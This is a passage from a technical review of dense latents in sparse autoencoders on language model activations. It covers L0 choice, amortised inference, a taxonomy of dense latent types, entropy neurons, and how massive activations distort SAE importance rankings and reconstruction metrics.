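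The cause is the reconstruction error itself. Suppose features $i$ and $j$ are both active, with strengths $m_i$ and $m_j$, but there is room for only one latent. Feature $j$ is then missing from the reconstruction, and tilting latent $i$ slightly towards it recovers some of what was lost. For a small tilt $\varepsilon$, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that the expected error $E$ changes at the rate

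$$\left.\frac{dE}{d\varepsilon}\right|_{\varepsilon=0} = -2\,P(A)\;\mathbb{E}[m_i m_j \mid A]$$

where $A$ is the event that latent $i$ fires, feature $j$ is active, and latent $j$ is left out. This is negative whenever $A$ can happen, so the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum. In a larger example with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, an SAE restricted to 5 active latents reached an error of 2.73 with mixed latents, while the correct dictionary under the same restriction had an error of 4.88. An L0 that was too high also led to mixing, but left many latents correct.

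On Gemma 2 2B, they estimate from the overlap between dictionary directions that an SAE on layer 12 needs an L0 of about 200 to 250. Classifiers recognising a property of text from a few latents also performed best in that range. Most public SAEs they checked have an L0 below 100.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not count dense latents, so linking them to L0 is an inference. An L0 that is too high lets the SAE activate more latents than it needs, and they suspect that at an L0 of 750 some latents fire too often while others still fire too little. This would produce dense latents without any dense feature. But if most public SAEs have an L0 that is too low, this explains their dense latents poorly. Sun and colleagues also varied the L0 and dictionary size at layer 12, and the latents aligned with PC1 did not disappear or noticeably increase in number. A latent that fires often may also be correct.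 Most of the 50 artificial features fire on more than 10% of inputs, and the SAE with the right L0 recovered them all.

An L0 that is too low can also favour a dense latent over the correct description. In the earlier example of 1,000 sparse features $g_j = 0.5\,m + 0.866\,h_j$, about ten features are active on each token. If only five latents can be active per token, five true latents with the best possible strengths leave an average squared error of about 4.7. One latent along $m$, which fires on nearly every token, and four along the $h_j$ leave about 4.5. A mixed dictionary might do better than either.

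### One encoder for every token

Classical sparse coding searches for the best latent strengths separately for each input. An SAE uses amortised inference, computing the strengths in a single pass through an encoder that is the same for all inputs. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) explains that this saves computation but loses some precision. The lost precision could produce a dense latent. When dictionary directions overlap, the encoder may pick up small contributions from many other features and activate a latent whose own feature is absent. Searching for the best strengths could show that the latent is unnecessary.

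Sun, Wang and Hu (2026), in *The Price of Amortized Inference in Sparse Autoencoders*, attribute four faults to the shared encoder: dense latents, dead latents, feature splitting (several narrow latents replace one general latent) and feature absorption (a specific latent takes over part of a general one, which then fails to fire where it should). They found that the faults trade off against each other during training, and that more sparsity typically makes several of them worse. When they replaced some or all of the encoder's work with optimisation for each input, various indicators of these faults improved significantly.

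The trade-off is a reason to be cautious about frequency penalties, since reducing dense latents may worsen another fault. The improvement under separate optimisation suggests that the shared encoder contributes to the faults as a group, but it doesn't show how much of the density the encoder causes. Better inference also cannot make a real low-rank component sparse. For example, exactly reconstructing 24 independent Gaussian coordinates takes at least 24 active latents, however their strengths are found. If latents remain dense after a full search for each input, the encoder is therefore unlikely to be the cause, although the dictionary could be.

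### Sparse features inside the removed subspace

The retraining experiment is strong evidence against the idea that SAEs produce dense latents whatever data they are trained on. It is weaker evidence that the model has dense features, because zeroing a subspace also removes the parts of sparse features that lie in it. A feature with unit direction $g$ loses a share $\lVert U^\top g \rVert^2$ of its energy, where the columns of $U$ span the subspace. Sun and colleagues' counts for the Gemma Scope SAE at layer 25 imply about 100 dense latents, which span at most about 100 of the model's 2,304 dimensions. A feature in a random direction would therefore lose at most about 4% of its energy on average, so a general loss of information is unlikely to explain why the dense latents did not return.

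Features that share a direction lose more when that direction is zeroed. In the example with 1,000 features, suppose an SAE with too small a budget has learned a dense latent along $m$. Zeroing $m$ removes a quarter of every feature's energy and leaves the $h_j$, which are sparse and perpendicular to $m$. A new SAE trained on what remains would not learn a dense latent. In the control, zeroing one of the $h_j$ leaves $m$ in place, so the dense latent would come back. The experiment would give the same result as on Gemma, although no feature in the data is dense.

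Another weakness of the control is that it matches the number of latents but not the variance, and dense latents probably account for much more variance than an equal number of sparse ones. Removing sparse directions until the lost variance was equal would show whether the difference came from the density of the latents or only from the amount of variance removed.

Sun and colleagues themselves suspect that some dense latents are "a noisy aggregation of sparse features", and they consider distinguishing these from true dense features an open problem. They add that dense latents may span the model's real dense directions without individually matching them, because latents that are so often active together can be recombined with little loss of sparsity. Their account of what dense latents encode covers fewer than half of them.

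## What information do the dense directions carry?

Dense latents carry several kinds of information. Sun and colleagues sorted those of Gemma 2 2B into six classes, using Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 latents on the residual stream at each of the model's 26 layers. Every class has an automated test:

| Class | Criterion | Where the latents appear |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Rank correlation above 0.4, in either direction, with distance from a text boundary | Sentence and paragraph position before layer 10, position in the whole text at all depths |
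| Meaningful word | AUC above 0.75 for predicting the latent from the part of speech | Early layers |
| Context binding | More than 75% of changes under steering go the intended way | Middle layers |
| Nullspace | More than 20% of the encoder vector's norm lies in the ten directions that the unembedding matrix reads most weakly | Last layers |
| Alphabet | At least 90 of the 100 tokens it promotes most, or suppresses most, share a first character | Dense only in the last layer |
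| PC1 | Cosine similarity above 0.75 with the first principal component | Throughout |

Sun and colleagues chose the cutoffs for illustration and do not expect the tests to be perfect. They use a fixed order of priority to classify the few latents that pass more than one test. They intervene in the model's activations only in the experiments on context binding and the nullspace, so the evidence for what the other classes do is weaker.

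### Position and word class

To find position latents, Sun and colleagues ran the model on 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens each and projected every activation onto each latent's decoder direction. They used this projection rather than the latent's strength because the direction might encode position even where the latent stays below its threshold. They then computed the Spearman correlation between the projection and the number of tokens since the start of the text, the last newline or the last full stop. This correlation compares ranks and equals 1 if one quantity always rises with the other.

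Newlines are only a proxy for paragraph breaks. When Sun and colleagues inserted extra newlines into a text, a paragraph latent in layer 5 kept its activation pattern, so it seems to follow real paragraph breaks. Latents that correlate with newlines also tend to correlate with full stops, since the two occur together in text, so some of these latents may mix two position signals.

Position is a natural candidate for a dense feature because every token has a position, and it affects what comes next. For example, a full stop is more likely after twenty words than after two. However, a rank correlation of 0.4 accounts for only 16% of the variance in the ranks, so a latent near that cutoff must also vary for other reasons.

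Other latents in the early layers respond to nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, which Sun and colleagues call meaningful words. They recorded the dense latents on about 200,000 tokens of the Brown Corpus, a collection of English texts with grammatical labels, and tested how well the label predicts whether a latent fires. They scored the predictions by AUC, which is 0.5 for a useless predictor and 1 for a perfect one. For a yes-or-no predictor, AUC is the average of the share of meaningful words among tokens where the latent fires and the share of other tokens among those where it doesn't.

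The category of meaningful words predicted when many dense latents in the early layers fire, with a score of about 0.8. If the error rate is the same for firing and silent tokens, about one in five tokens that activate such a latent are not meaningful words, and about one in five that don't activate it are. Nouns and proper nouns together were also a good predictor, while verbs, articles and prepositions did worse. In one pair of latents in layer 2, the first fires on meaningful words and the second on function words such as "the" and "in". The second also fires on proper nouns, which count as meaningful words, so the label only approximates what these latents track. Their density is expected, because a latent for a property that divides text roughly in half must fire on about half of all tokens.

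### Concepts that depend on the context

Some latents in the middle layers stay active over long stretches of text, and position does not explain when they switch on. Within an antipodal pair, the active latent often changes when the text moves to a new topic or entity. In one text, a pair in layer 12 seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, and in another it seemed to separate healthcare from a press conference.

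Sun and colleagues suggest that such a direction works like a register that marks the currently active concept, which differs from text to text. This would conflict with the usual assumption that a direction has the same meaning everywhere, and would explain why these latents look like noise to anyone who compares the passages they fire on.

To test the idea, they steered the model along these directions:

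1. They gave Gemma 2 2B at least 400 tokens of a text and collected the phrases, each at least five tokens long, on which either latent of a pair had fired.
2. They let the model continue the text. A second language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether the continuation was closer to the phrases of the first latent, to those of the second, or unclear.
3. They repeated this with steering. On the last token, they removed the part of the activation that lies in the span of the pair and added the direction of one latent, at twice the strength it had reached earlier in the text.

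They scored each pair on the cases where steering changed the judge's verdict. If steering only disturbed the text at random, roughly half of these changes should go the intended way. The share was 81.5% for one pair in layer 13 and 76.5% for one in layer 12.

For the eleven best-scoring pairs, all in layers 12 to 17, the judge rated 2% to 5% of the continuations unclear. When it compared the continuations with phrases on which the same latents had fired in other texts, it rated 53% to 80% unclear. This difference is limited evidence that a latent's meaning depends on context. The judge would probably give more unclear verdicts out of context even if the meaning were fixed, because a continuation usually shares its subject with the text before it and rarely with unrelated texts.

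The changed verdicts are better evidence because they show that a direction can select between two concepts within one text, but the direction could still have a fixed, very abstract meaning. Gemini explained a layer-12 latent with answers such as references to a particular series of books when the examples came from a single text, and lists of related items when they came from different texts. Sun and colleagues note that explanations of any latent may overfit a single text in this way, and they say their experiments support context binding but do not prove it.

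### How directions with almost no effect on the logits change the output

The singular value decomposition of the unembedding matrix $W_U$ gives a set of perpendicular directions in the residual stream, each with a singular value that measures how strongly the logits respond to a step in that direction. If the singular value is zero, the direction is in the null space of $W_U$, and moving along it has no direct effect on any logit.

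*Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) found that the directions with the smallest singular values account for a substantial part of the residual stream's norm but have little direct effect on the next token. Cancedda linked these directions to attention sinks, which are tokens, such as the first one in a text, that attract attention by default. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) found that models also use these directions to control their confidence.

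In GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions, the singular values of the unembedding matrix drop sharply to almost zero around the 755th. The last dozen or so directions therefore form an effective null space. This is surprising because the matrix maps to 50,257 logits, more than enough to use all 768 dimensions. The model in effect leaves part of its capacity to influence the logits directly unused.

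Certain neurons in the last MLP layer write almost exclusively into this space. Their output weights are unusually large even though training penalizes large weights, which suggests that these neurons are useful. Earlier work named them entropy neurons because changing their activation strongly affects the entropy of the output distribution, $H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$. The entropy is low when the model puts nearly all its probability on one token and high when it spreads the probability over many.

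The effect comes from the final normalisation. Let $v$ be the part of the final vector that the unembedding matrix reads and $n$ the perpendicular part in the effective null space. With the gains of RMSNorm absorbed into $W_U$, the logits in $d$ dimensions are

$$W_U\,\frac{v+n}{\mathrm{RMS}(v+n)} \approx \sqrt{d}\;\frac{W_U\,v}{\sqrt{\lVert v\rVert^2 + \lVert n\rVert^2}}$$

The vector $n$ disappears from the numerator but remains in the denominator, so making it longer shrinks every logit by the same factor. This is equivalent to raising the softmax temperature.

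Suppose that $v$ has length 3 and the logits of three tokens are 4, 2 and 0 when $n$ is zero. If $n$ grows to length 4, the whole vector grows from length 3 to length 5, and the logits fall to 2.4, 1.2 and 0. The tokens stay in the same order, but the probability of the first drops from 87% to 72%, and the entropy rises from 0.44 to 0.75 nats. The output depends only on the length of $n$, however many dimensions the null space has.

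To check this mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues set one neuron at a time to its average activation and measured the change in the model's loss on 25,600 tokens. They measured both the total effect, with the normalisation scale free to respond, and the direct effect, with the scale held at its original value. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two effects did not differ significantly. For six entropy neurons, the direct effect was much smaller than the total effect, in some cases a small fraction of it. They obtained broadly consistent results in GPT-2 Medium, two Pythia models, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B.

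Stolfo and colleagues also studied the strongest of these neurons in GPT-2 Small on repeated text, where the model can predict the next token very confidently by copying. They repeated a 100-token passage and, during the repetition, capped the neuron's activation at its first-pass average. The output entropy fell by up to 70%, so the neuron normally lowers the model's confidence. On ordinary text, it slightly increases the loss when the model is right and prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong.

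The mechanism can also be tested in a model without normalisation. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that removing the top three such neurons from GPT-2 Medium lowered the entropy by over 3% and changed the loss by only 0.1%. In a version of the model without LayerNorm, removing them changed neither. This is strong evidence for the mechanism because it does not depend on artificially freezing the scale.

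### Nullspace latents with the normalisation frozen

SAE latents should represent a subspace with a large norm, because reconstructing it lowers the SAE's error. Sun and colleagues therefore searched layer 25, the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, for latents whose encoder vectors lie partly in the ten directions with the smallest singular values. A random vector in the model's 2,304 dimensions would have about 7% of its norm there, and 99.6% of the latents had less than 20%. About 65 latents had at least 20%, and three-quarters of those were dense. These dense ones accounted for 40% of all dense latents in that SAE.

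The 20% cutoff is generous, because a latent with 20% of its norm in the subspace has only 4% of its squared norm there. Many latents in this class may therefore respond mostly to something outside the subspace. They are also hard to interpret by the usual methods, because the passages on which they fire show no clear pattern and the tokens they promote are mostly ones the model hardly learned in training.

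For the causal test, Sun and colleagues took latents above a stricter cutoff of 30%, one from each antipodal pair. They removed the variation along each latent's decoder direction by replacing the activation's value there with the decoder bias's, and measured the change in output entropy on 10,000 tokens. Some of these latents shifted the entropy much more than 50 randomly chosen latents did. Latent 14325 had by far the largest effect, and removing the variation along its direction lowered the entropy.

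They then repeated the ablation with the RMSNorm scale frozen at its original value, and the change in entropy shrank substantially. Layer 25 suits this test because only the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix come after it. With the scale frozen, any remaining effect must come from the direction's direct effect on the logits.

Freezing the scale shows how the ablation acts, but does not prove that the model regulates its confidence this way. Removing variation along any direction with a large norm can change the scale, whatever that direction is for. The 50 random latents are a poor control for this because most latents are sparse and probably contribute much less norm on an average token. A better control would remove the same amount of norm along other directions.

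Two other findings make regulation the more likely explanation. The combined activation of latent 14325 and its antipodal partner, 13748, correlates strongly with output entropy when the model runs normally. Entropy neurons are also a known way for a model to write such a signal. Evidence that particular neurons in Gemma 2 2B drive this pair would strengthen this explanation.

Some nullspace latents, however, had a negligible effect on entropy. Sun and colleagues speculate that these may track other internal signals, such as the attention sinks that Cancedda linked to the same subspace.

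Later studies of entropy neurons suggest that they do more than control confidence. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) reports that removing these neurons changed whether several models relied on the context or on stored knowledge, and did so more often than removing random sets of neurons. Exact rescaling of the logits cannot change which token is most likely, so if the answers were the models' most likely continuations, the neurons must also have had some direct effect on the logits.

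Entropy neurons seem to form before post-training. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found that base models and their post-trained versions largely share the same entropy neurons, with very similar weights. It concluded that these neurons cannot explain why the models differ in confidence.

### The first letter of the next token

Alphabet latents, unlike nullspace latents, act directly on the logits. Each raises or lowers the logits of many tokens that start with the same letter. Sun and colleagues found them by multiplying each latent's decoder direction by the unembedding matrix and inspecting the 100 tokens with the largest positive and negative results. At layer 25, only normalisation comes between the latent and the unembedding matrix, so these results are a good guide to the latent's direct effect, but they give no information about when it fires.

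Layer 25 has 114 alphabet latents, of which 21 are dense. These 21 make up about 20% of the layer's dense latents. The latent for R fires on 16% of tokens and the one for U on 11%. Far fewer than 11% of English words start with U, so the U latent must often fire before other words. It may adjust the odds of U words more generally.

The other 93 alphabet latents are not dense, and many of them are more specific, such as one for tokens beginning with "br" that fires on only 0.6% of tokens. Sun and colleagues attribute the range of densities to feature splitting, possibly driven by how common each letter combination is. The 10% threshold thus divides a single family of latents, and their density seems to reflect how finely the SAE has split the alphabet more than a difference in kind between directions.

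### One pair for the first principal component

In the taxonomy's analysis, an antipodal pair of dense latents consistently reconstructs most of the first principal component (PC1), with a cosine similarity above 0.75. The other dense latents have little of their norm in PC1, or even in the top five components together, although the leading components carry much of the variance. These results only partly support a narrower workshop forerunner, *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents* (Stolfo, Wu and Sachan, 2025), which reported that dense latents align with principal directions of variance.

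The pair of latents aligned with PC1 generally has no obvious interpretation and belongs to none of the other classes. A cosine similarity of 0.75 leaves 44% of a latent's squared length outside PC1, so these latents may combine PC1 with other directions.

This finding makes it harder to assume that all reports of a dense component describe the same thing. The rank-24 component that Deng and colleagues learned in Gemma 2 2B is nearly identical to the top 24 principal components. Sun and colleagues' test does not cover components 6 to 24. Unless most dense latents lie there, the space these latents span is largely different from the rank-24 component.

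### Changes from layer to layer

The information in dense latents changes with depth. In the first layers they mostly reflect the current token and its position, in the middle layers they follow the content of the text, and in the last layers they mostly prepare the output. Sun and colleagues found two subspaces earlier in the model, one in layers 0 to 4 and the other in layers 10 to 22. The dense latents of the last few layers span a space at large angles to both. The alphabet and nullspace latents appear at the same point as this change.

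Later layers receive what earlier layers write, so separate SAEs on neighbouring layers would find much the same direction even if the model computed the signal only once. The break near the output means that later layers have added new dense signals, removed old ones, or both.

The share of dense latents is stable from layer 5 to layer 23 and rises in the last two layers. Layers 0 to 4 show irregular peaks in the number of latents with firing rates just above 5% and 10%, mostly from latents that track word class. The peaks are absent at thresholds of 20% and 30%, and Sun and colleagues attribute them to variation between SAE training runs. The number of dense latents counted at a 10% threshold can therefore depend on the particular SAE, at least in the early layers.

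### The unexplained half, and other models

The six classes together cover less than half of the dense latents. Coverage is probably better near the output than in other layers, since the nullspace and alphabet classes alone account for up to 60% of the dense latents in layer 25.

Some of the remainder may have interpretations that the six tests cannot detect. The workshop paper *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* mentions latents that fire on numeric data, which have no class of their own in the later taxonomy. Token frequency is another possible interpretation. In Pythia-410M, Stolfo and colleagues found neurons that raise or lower every token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency, which moves the output towards or away from the token frequencies in the training text. This signal needs only one direction in logit space and is relevant to every prediction, so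 an SAE might well represent it with a dense latent.

In "Interpretable dense features", part of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Chen and Batson examined the ten most frequently active features of a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features, trained on one of Anthropic's Haiku models. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it predicts the outputs of MLP layers instead of rebuilding its own input. Chen and Batson found plausible interpretations for six of the ten features. Many of these concern tokenization or grammar, such as features for content words, newlines, commas, and places where a sentence may end. Anthropic asks readers to treat such updates like preliminary results from a lab meeting.

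Chen and Batson had expected the transcoder, with its 30 million features, to split these dense features into rarer ones. It did not, which suggests that a small dictionary is not the main reason for dense features, at least for simple grammatical properties. Only the content-word feature has a clear counterpart among the workshop paper's latents, but differences between the models and methods could explain the lack of other matches.

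The transcoder's dense features do not form antipodal pairs. Even the two features closest to opposite in meaning, one for tokens unlikely to end a sentence and one for possible ends of sentences or clauses, have a cosine similarity of only −0.14. Chen and Batson point out that there is no reason to expect them to form such pairs. Two opposite SAE latents represent the two ends of one line in the residual stream, whereas two opposite transcoder features would have to perform computations with opposite effects. The pairs in SAEs are therefore evidence about the activations an SAE reconstructs, and do not imply that the model's layers compute dense information in opposing pairs.

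## How much of the dense component comes from a few extreme activations?

In the middle layers of many language models, PC1 alone holds more than 90% of the residual stream's variance. Most of that variance comes from about 1% to 3% of tokens, on which a few coordinates take extremely large values, called massive activations. PC1's large share of the variance is therefore weaker evidence for a dense component than it appears.

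Massive activations appear in the same few coordinates each time, so they are easy to confuse with outlier dimensions, which are often large on every token. Many tokens with massive activations are also attention sinks.

### Where massive activations come from

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) credits Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) with showing that massive activations can be mostly independent of the input and attract attention to their tokens. *House of Cards* (2024) reports that the token marking the start of a text always has massive activations. Attention sinks can also form on later tokens that carry little meaning, such as full stops and newlines.

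*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traced massive activations through Llama and Qwen models. One or two early blocks (a block is an attention or MLP layer) write the extreme values into the residual stream. Later blocks add far less to the same coordinates, so the values persist until one or a few blocks near the end cancel them by writing the opposite values. In Llama 2 7B, the fourth of 64 blocks writes the extreme values and the 62nd cancels them.

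The source is usually an MLP layer that multiplies two linear readings of its input. For the tokens in question, Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that coordinate $k$ of the output in Llama 2 7B is approximately

$$y_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s^\top \tilde h)^2$$

where $\tilde h$ is the normalised input, $s$ is a unit vector, and $\lambda_k$ is very large for a few coordinates. Those coordinates share nearly the same $s$, so they become extreme together and in fixed proportions. Because of the square, an input twice as closely aligned with $s$ produces an output four times as large.

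This derivation treats the layer's activation function, SiLU, as if it returned its input unchanged. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that this approximation holds for only a few models, and proposes instead that one channel triggers the massive activations when its value is large or small enough. There is less disagreement about where massive activations emerge. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also finds that they emerge abruptly in one layer, and that their direction is stable afterwards.

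Suppose two of a vector's 4,096 coordinates are 2,000 and 1,000, and the rest are around 1 in size. RMSNorm scales the two large coordinates to about 57 and 29 and the others to about 0.03. Tokens with the same two extreme values therefore give later layers almost the same input, even if their small coordinates differ. Sun, Canziani and colleagues describe these near-constant vectors as implicit parameters that attention layers can use to build sinks.

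An attention head's weights add up to 1, so attention to a sink leaves less for other tokens. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that sinks adjust the output of individual heads and bias some heads towards nearby tokens. *Mind the Spike* (2026) cites earlier work showing that attention to sinks on the first tokens depends on position, not content. Models do not strictly need massive activations to form sinks. Sun, Canziani and colleagues suppressed massive activations by arranging normalisation differently, and the models kept their sinks and predicted text just as well.

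### High variance on one token in a hundred

Suppose that one token in a hundred has the value 3,000 along some direction, that all other tokens have the value zero there, and that the variance in all other directions totals 10,000. The variance along the first direction is

$$0.01 \times 0.99 \times 3{,}000^2 = 89{,}100$$

which is about 90% of the total, although the direction is inactive on 99% of tokens. A Gaussian coordinate with a standard deviation of 298 would have the same variance, so principal component analysis would give the same result for both. An SAE, however, can represent the first coordinate exactly with a single latent that fires on 1% of tokens.

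High variance is therefore not evidence of density. Recomputing the principal components without the most extreme tokens is a simple way to distinguish the two cases.

Delisle and Tan studied ten models: GPT-2, four Pythia models from 70M to 6.9B, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and 70B, and Gemma-2-2B and 9B. They ran each model on five million tokens of Wikipedia text, in passages of up to 128 tokens, and took activations from the middle layer, such as layer 6 of 12 in GPT-2 and layer 14 of 28 in Qwen-2.5-7B. PC1 accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance, with the lowest shares in the two Gemma models and the highest in Qwen-2.5-7B.

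GPT-2 is close to the example above. About 1.4% of its tokens have an unusually large norm. The reported errors imply that these tokens lie about 3,000 away from the rest along PC1, while the total variance in all other directions is about 4,000. Leaving out the first token of each passage reduced PC1's share from 97% to 4% in GPT-2 and from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B. In Gemma-2-2B, leaving out special tokens as well reduced it from 77% to 15%.

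The same exclusion of first positions hardly affected Pythia-1.4B, where PC1 kept 92% of the variance, or Qwen-2.5-7B, where it kept 99.7%. This does not show that PC1 is dense in these models, because they also have extreme tokens at later positions. Large-norm tokens are 2.9% of all tokens in Pythia-1.4B and 1.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B, while first positions are only about 1.3%. In a related model, Qwen3-8B, Delisle and Tan excluded tokens by norm instead of position. Dropping the most extreme 0.8% of activations lowered PC1's share of the variance from 99.7% to 2.9% at layer 7 and from 99.1% to 2.5% at layer 18.

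PC1's share also varies with depth. In Pythia-160M, it was 10% after the first layer, above 90% from the fourth to the eighth, and 6% after the final normalisation. In copies of the model with random weights, it stayed around 4% to 5% throughout, so training produces the dominant direction.

A model's dependence on PC1 can come from the same few tokens. When Delisle and Tan replaced GPT-2's coordinate along PC1 with its overall mean, cross-entropy rose from 3.93 to 4.73. When they replaced the coordinate with its mean at the same position in the passage, cross-entropy stayed at 3.93. So GPT-2 depends on the extreme value at the first token but uses almost none of the other variation along PC1. Llama-3.1-8B behaved the same way. In Qwen-2.5-7B, using the position's mean still raised cross-entropy from 2.58 to 4.44, as expected if its extreme tokens can appear anywhere.

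### Importance rankings that change from run to run

Researchers often select latents for study by removing each one from the SAE's reconstruction and ranking them by how much the model's cross-entropy rises. Delisle and Tan tested whether this ranking is reproducible. For each model, they trained several TopK SAEs, usually five, with 64 active latents and different random seeds. They counted a latent as shared if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of a latent in another run.

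In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of a random 50. Qwen-2.5-7B and the three larger Pythia models gave similar results, and the effect was weaker in the two Llama models. In the two Gemma models, the top 50 were more reproducible than the dictionary as a whole, with 87% and 92% shared between runs against 58%. In Pythia-70M, the top 50 were about as reproducible as the rest.

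The instability arises because an SAE can rebuild a single direction in many ways. Suppose the activation is $a v$, where $v$ is the unit direction of PC1, and let $u$ be any unit vector perpendicular to it. Two latents with the directions

$$d_\pm = \cos\theta\; v \pm \sin\theta\; u$$

reproduce the activation exactly if each has the strength $a/(2\cos\theta)$, because their components along $u$ cancel. Any choice of $u$ and any angle between 0 and 90 degrees will do. A TopK SAE pays nothing for large strengths, so its objective does not favour one solution over another, and each run can settle on different latents.

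Removing one of the two latents leaves a squared error of $a^2/(4\cos^2\theta)$. If $\cos^2\theta$ is 0.1, this is $2.5a^2$, whereas removing both leaves $a^2$. Most of the damage from removing one latent comes from the component along $u$, which nothing cancels any more. Delisle and Tan confirmed this by removing only the part of each top-50 latent that lies outside PC1. In GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and two Pythia models, this reproduced 88% to 100% of the damage from removing the whole latent. The high importance scores are therefore largely a side effect of removing latents one at a time.

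Each model had between 38 and 106 of these partly aligned latents, which Delisle and Tan call tiles. In GPT-2, about 63 of the 64 active latents were at least slightly aligned with PC1 on large-norm tokens, compared with fewer than three on ordinary tokens. So most tiles in GPT-2 are sparse latents that activate together on a few tokens, and they should not count as evidence for a dense component.

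Penalizing latent strengths should remove the ambiguity, because the total strength of the two latents, $|a|/\cos\theta$, is smallest when both point along $v$. In GPT-2, adding an L1 penalty to the TopK objective raised the shared fraction of the top 50 from 6.4% to 94.9% and changed sparsity and reconstruction error by less than 1%. Standard ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty had stable rankings in all eight models tested, but BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs had the same problem as TopK.

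With the penalty, partly aligned latents still made up 73% of GPT-2's top 50, and their total number rose from 65 to about 1,300. The penalty therefore did not simply replace the tiles with one latent along PC1, but different runs did agree on the partly aligned latents much more often. The proof covers an activation that consists only of PC1, so it does not explain why the runs converge on these particular latents.

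### How 99.96% can be explained while a third is missing

Massive activations also distort the fraction of variance unexplained. Let $w_1$ be PC1's share of the variance. The total then splits into

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1 - w_1)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{content}}$$

where the last term covers everything outside PC1, which Delisle and Tan call content. In Qwen-2.5-7B, $w_1$ is 99.888%, so content makes up only 0.112% of the variance. The SAE rebuilds PC1 almost perfectly and leaves 33% of the content unexplained. The total is then 0.00112 × 0.33, or about 0.0004, and the SAE appears to explain 99.96% of the variance.

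When the error along PC1 is negligible, the total error understates the content error by a factor of $1/(1-w_1)$. This factor is about 890 in Qwen-2.5-7B and 32 in GPT-2, but 3 to 5 in the Gemma models. In nine models, the actual ratio of content error to total error matched the formula to within 0.2%.

Published SAEs are less affected when their developers normalise activations or discard extreme ones. For the Gemma Scope SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, evaluated without start-of-text tokens, the ratio was 1.25 at layer 12 and 1.04 at layer 22. By the same formula, PC1 held about 20% of the variance on the remaining tokens at layer 12 and about 4% at layer 22. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues used this model to classify dense latents, and used its last layer in their retraining experiment. Massive activations are therefore unlikely to explain most of their findings. Also, a feature present on 1% to 3% of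 tokens cannot directly cause a latent to fire on more than 10%.

### Training an SAE without PC1

As a remedy, Delisle and Tan propose a PC1 bypass:

1. Subtract the mean activation $\mu$ and compute the unit direction $v_1$ of PC1.
2. Remove the component along $v_1$ from every activation and train the SAE on what remains.
3. When using the SAE, add the mean and the removed component back to its output.

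The reconstruction becomes

$$\hat{x} = \mu + b_{\mathrm{dec}} + W_{\mathrm{dec}} f + v_1 v_1^\top (x - \mu)$$

where $f$ holds the latent strengths for the activation without PC1. The last term is in effect a dense path of rank one, with a fixed direction, whereas the rank-24 path of Deng and colleagues is learned. In the following table, harm means the delta loss.

| Model | Top 50 shared between runs, standard → bypass | Content variance unexplained, standard → bypass | Reduction in harm |
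|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.5% → 73% | 14.1% → 13.7% | 8.3% |
| Pythia-70M | 47.5% → 81% | 11.3% → 11.2% | 0.6% |
| Pythia-160M | 13% → 83% | 14.9% → 14.7% | 7.8% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 6% → 92% | 22.7% → 22.3% | 10.4% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4% → 95.5% | 28.4% → 27.8% | 10.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.5% → 94.5% | 25.5% → 24.3% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6% → 99.5% | 33.0% → 21.8% | 43.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 87% → 93.5% | 20.8% → 20.6% | 4.7% |
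| Gemma-2-9B | 92% → 94.5% | 21.7% → 21.5% | 2.8% |

In the models with unstable rankings, the shared fraction of the top 50 rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The headline 44% reduction in harm to the model's predictions occurred only in Qwen-2.5-7B. In the other models, the reduction was at most 10.6% and the content error hardly changed. Some of the improvement comes from the extra number that the bypass carries for PC1. With one fewer active latent to compensate (63 instead of 64), the bypass kept 99% of the gain in content reconstruction in Qwen-2.5-7B and 68% to 80% in three other models.

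Leaving partly aligned latents out of an existing SAE's ranking stabilises the ranking without retraining, and gave shared fractions of 77.5% to 96%. In Pythia-1.4B, the latents selected this way were also more useful. Delisle and Tan edited five latents to switch the model's preferred verb between "is" and "are" to match a changed subject. This never worked with latents from the original top 50, but worked in 32% of cases with latents from the filtered ranking. In Gemma-2-2B, the success rate was about 65% with either ranking.

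The problem seems to involve one direction rather than a larger low-rank subspace. In a smaller experiment on Pythia-160M, two runs shared 4% of their top 50 latents when trained on the full activations and 86% after PC1 was removed. Removing the first 5, 10, 20 or 50 components gave an overlap of 74% to 84%. If the other leading components are dense, they do not make the ranking unstable in this model. The bypass still leaves 11% to 28% of the content variance unexplained, so massive activations are not the main reason these SAEs reconstruct content imperfectly.

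### Constant offsets and latents that never fire

Outlier dimensions that are large on every token cause a different problem. They contribute little variance but shift the mean activation far from zero. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, measure the severity of this shift by

$$\gamma = \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert}{\lVert \sigma \rVert}$$

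where $\mu$ is the mean activation and $\sigma$ is the vector of standard deviations, one for each coordinate. Before training, when the biases are zero, the input to latent $i$ splits into a constant and a varying part:

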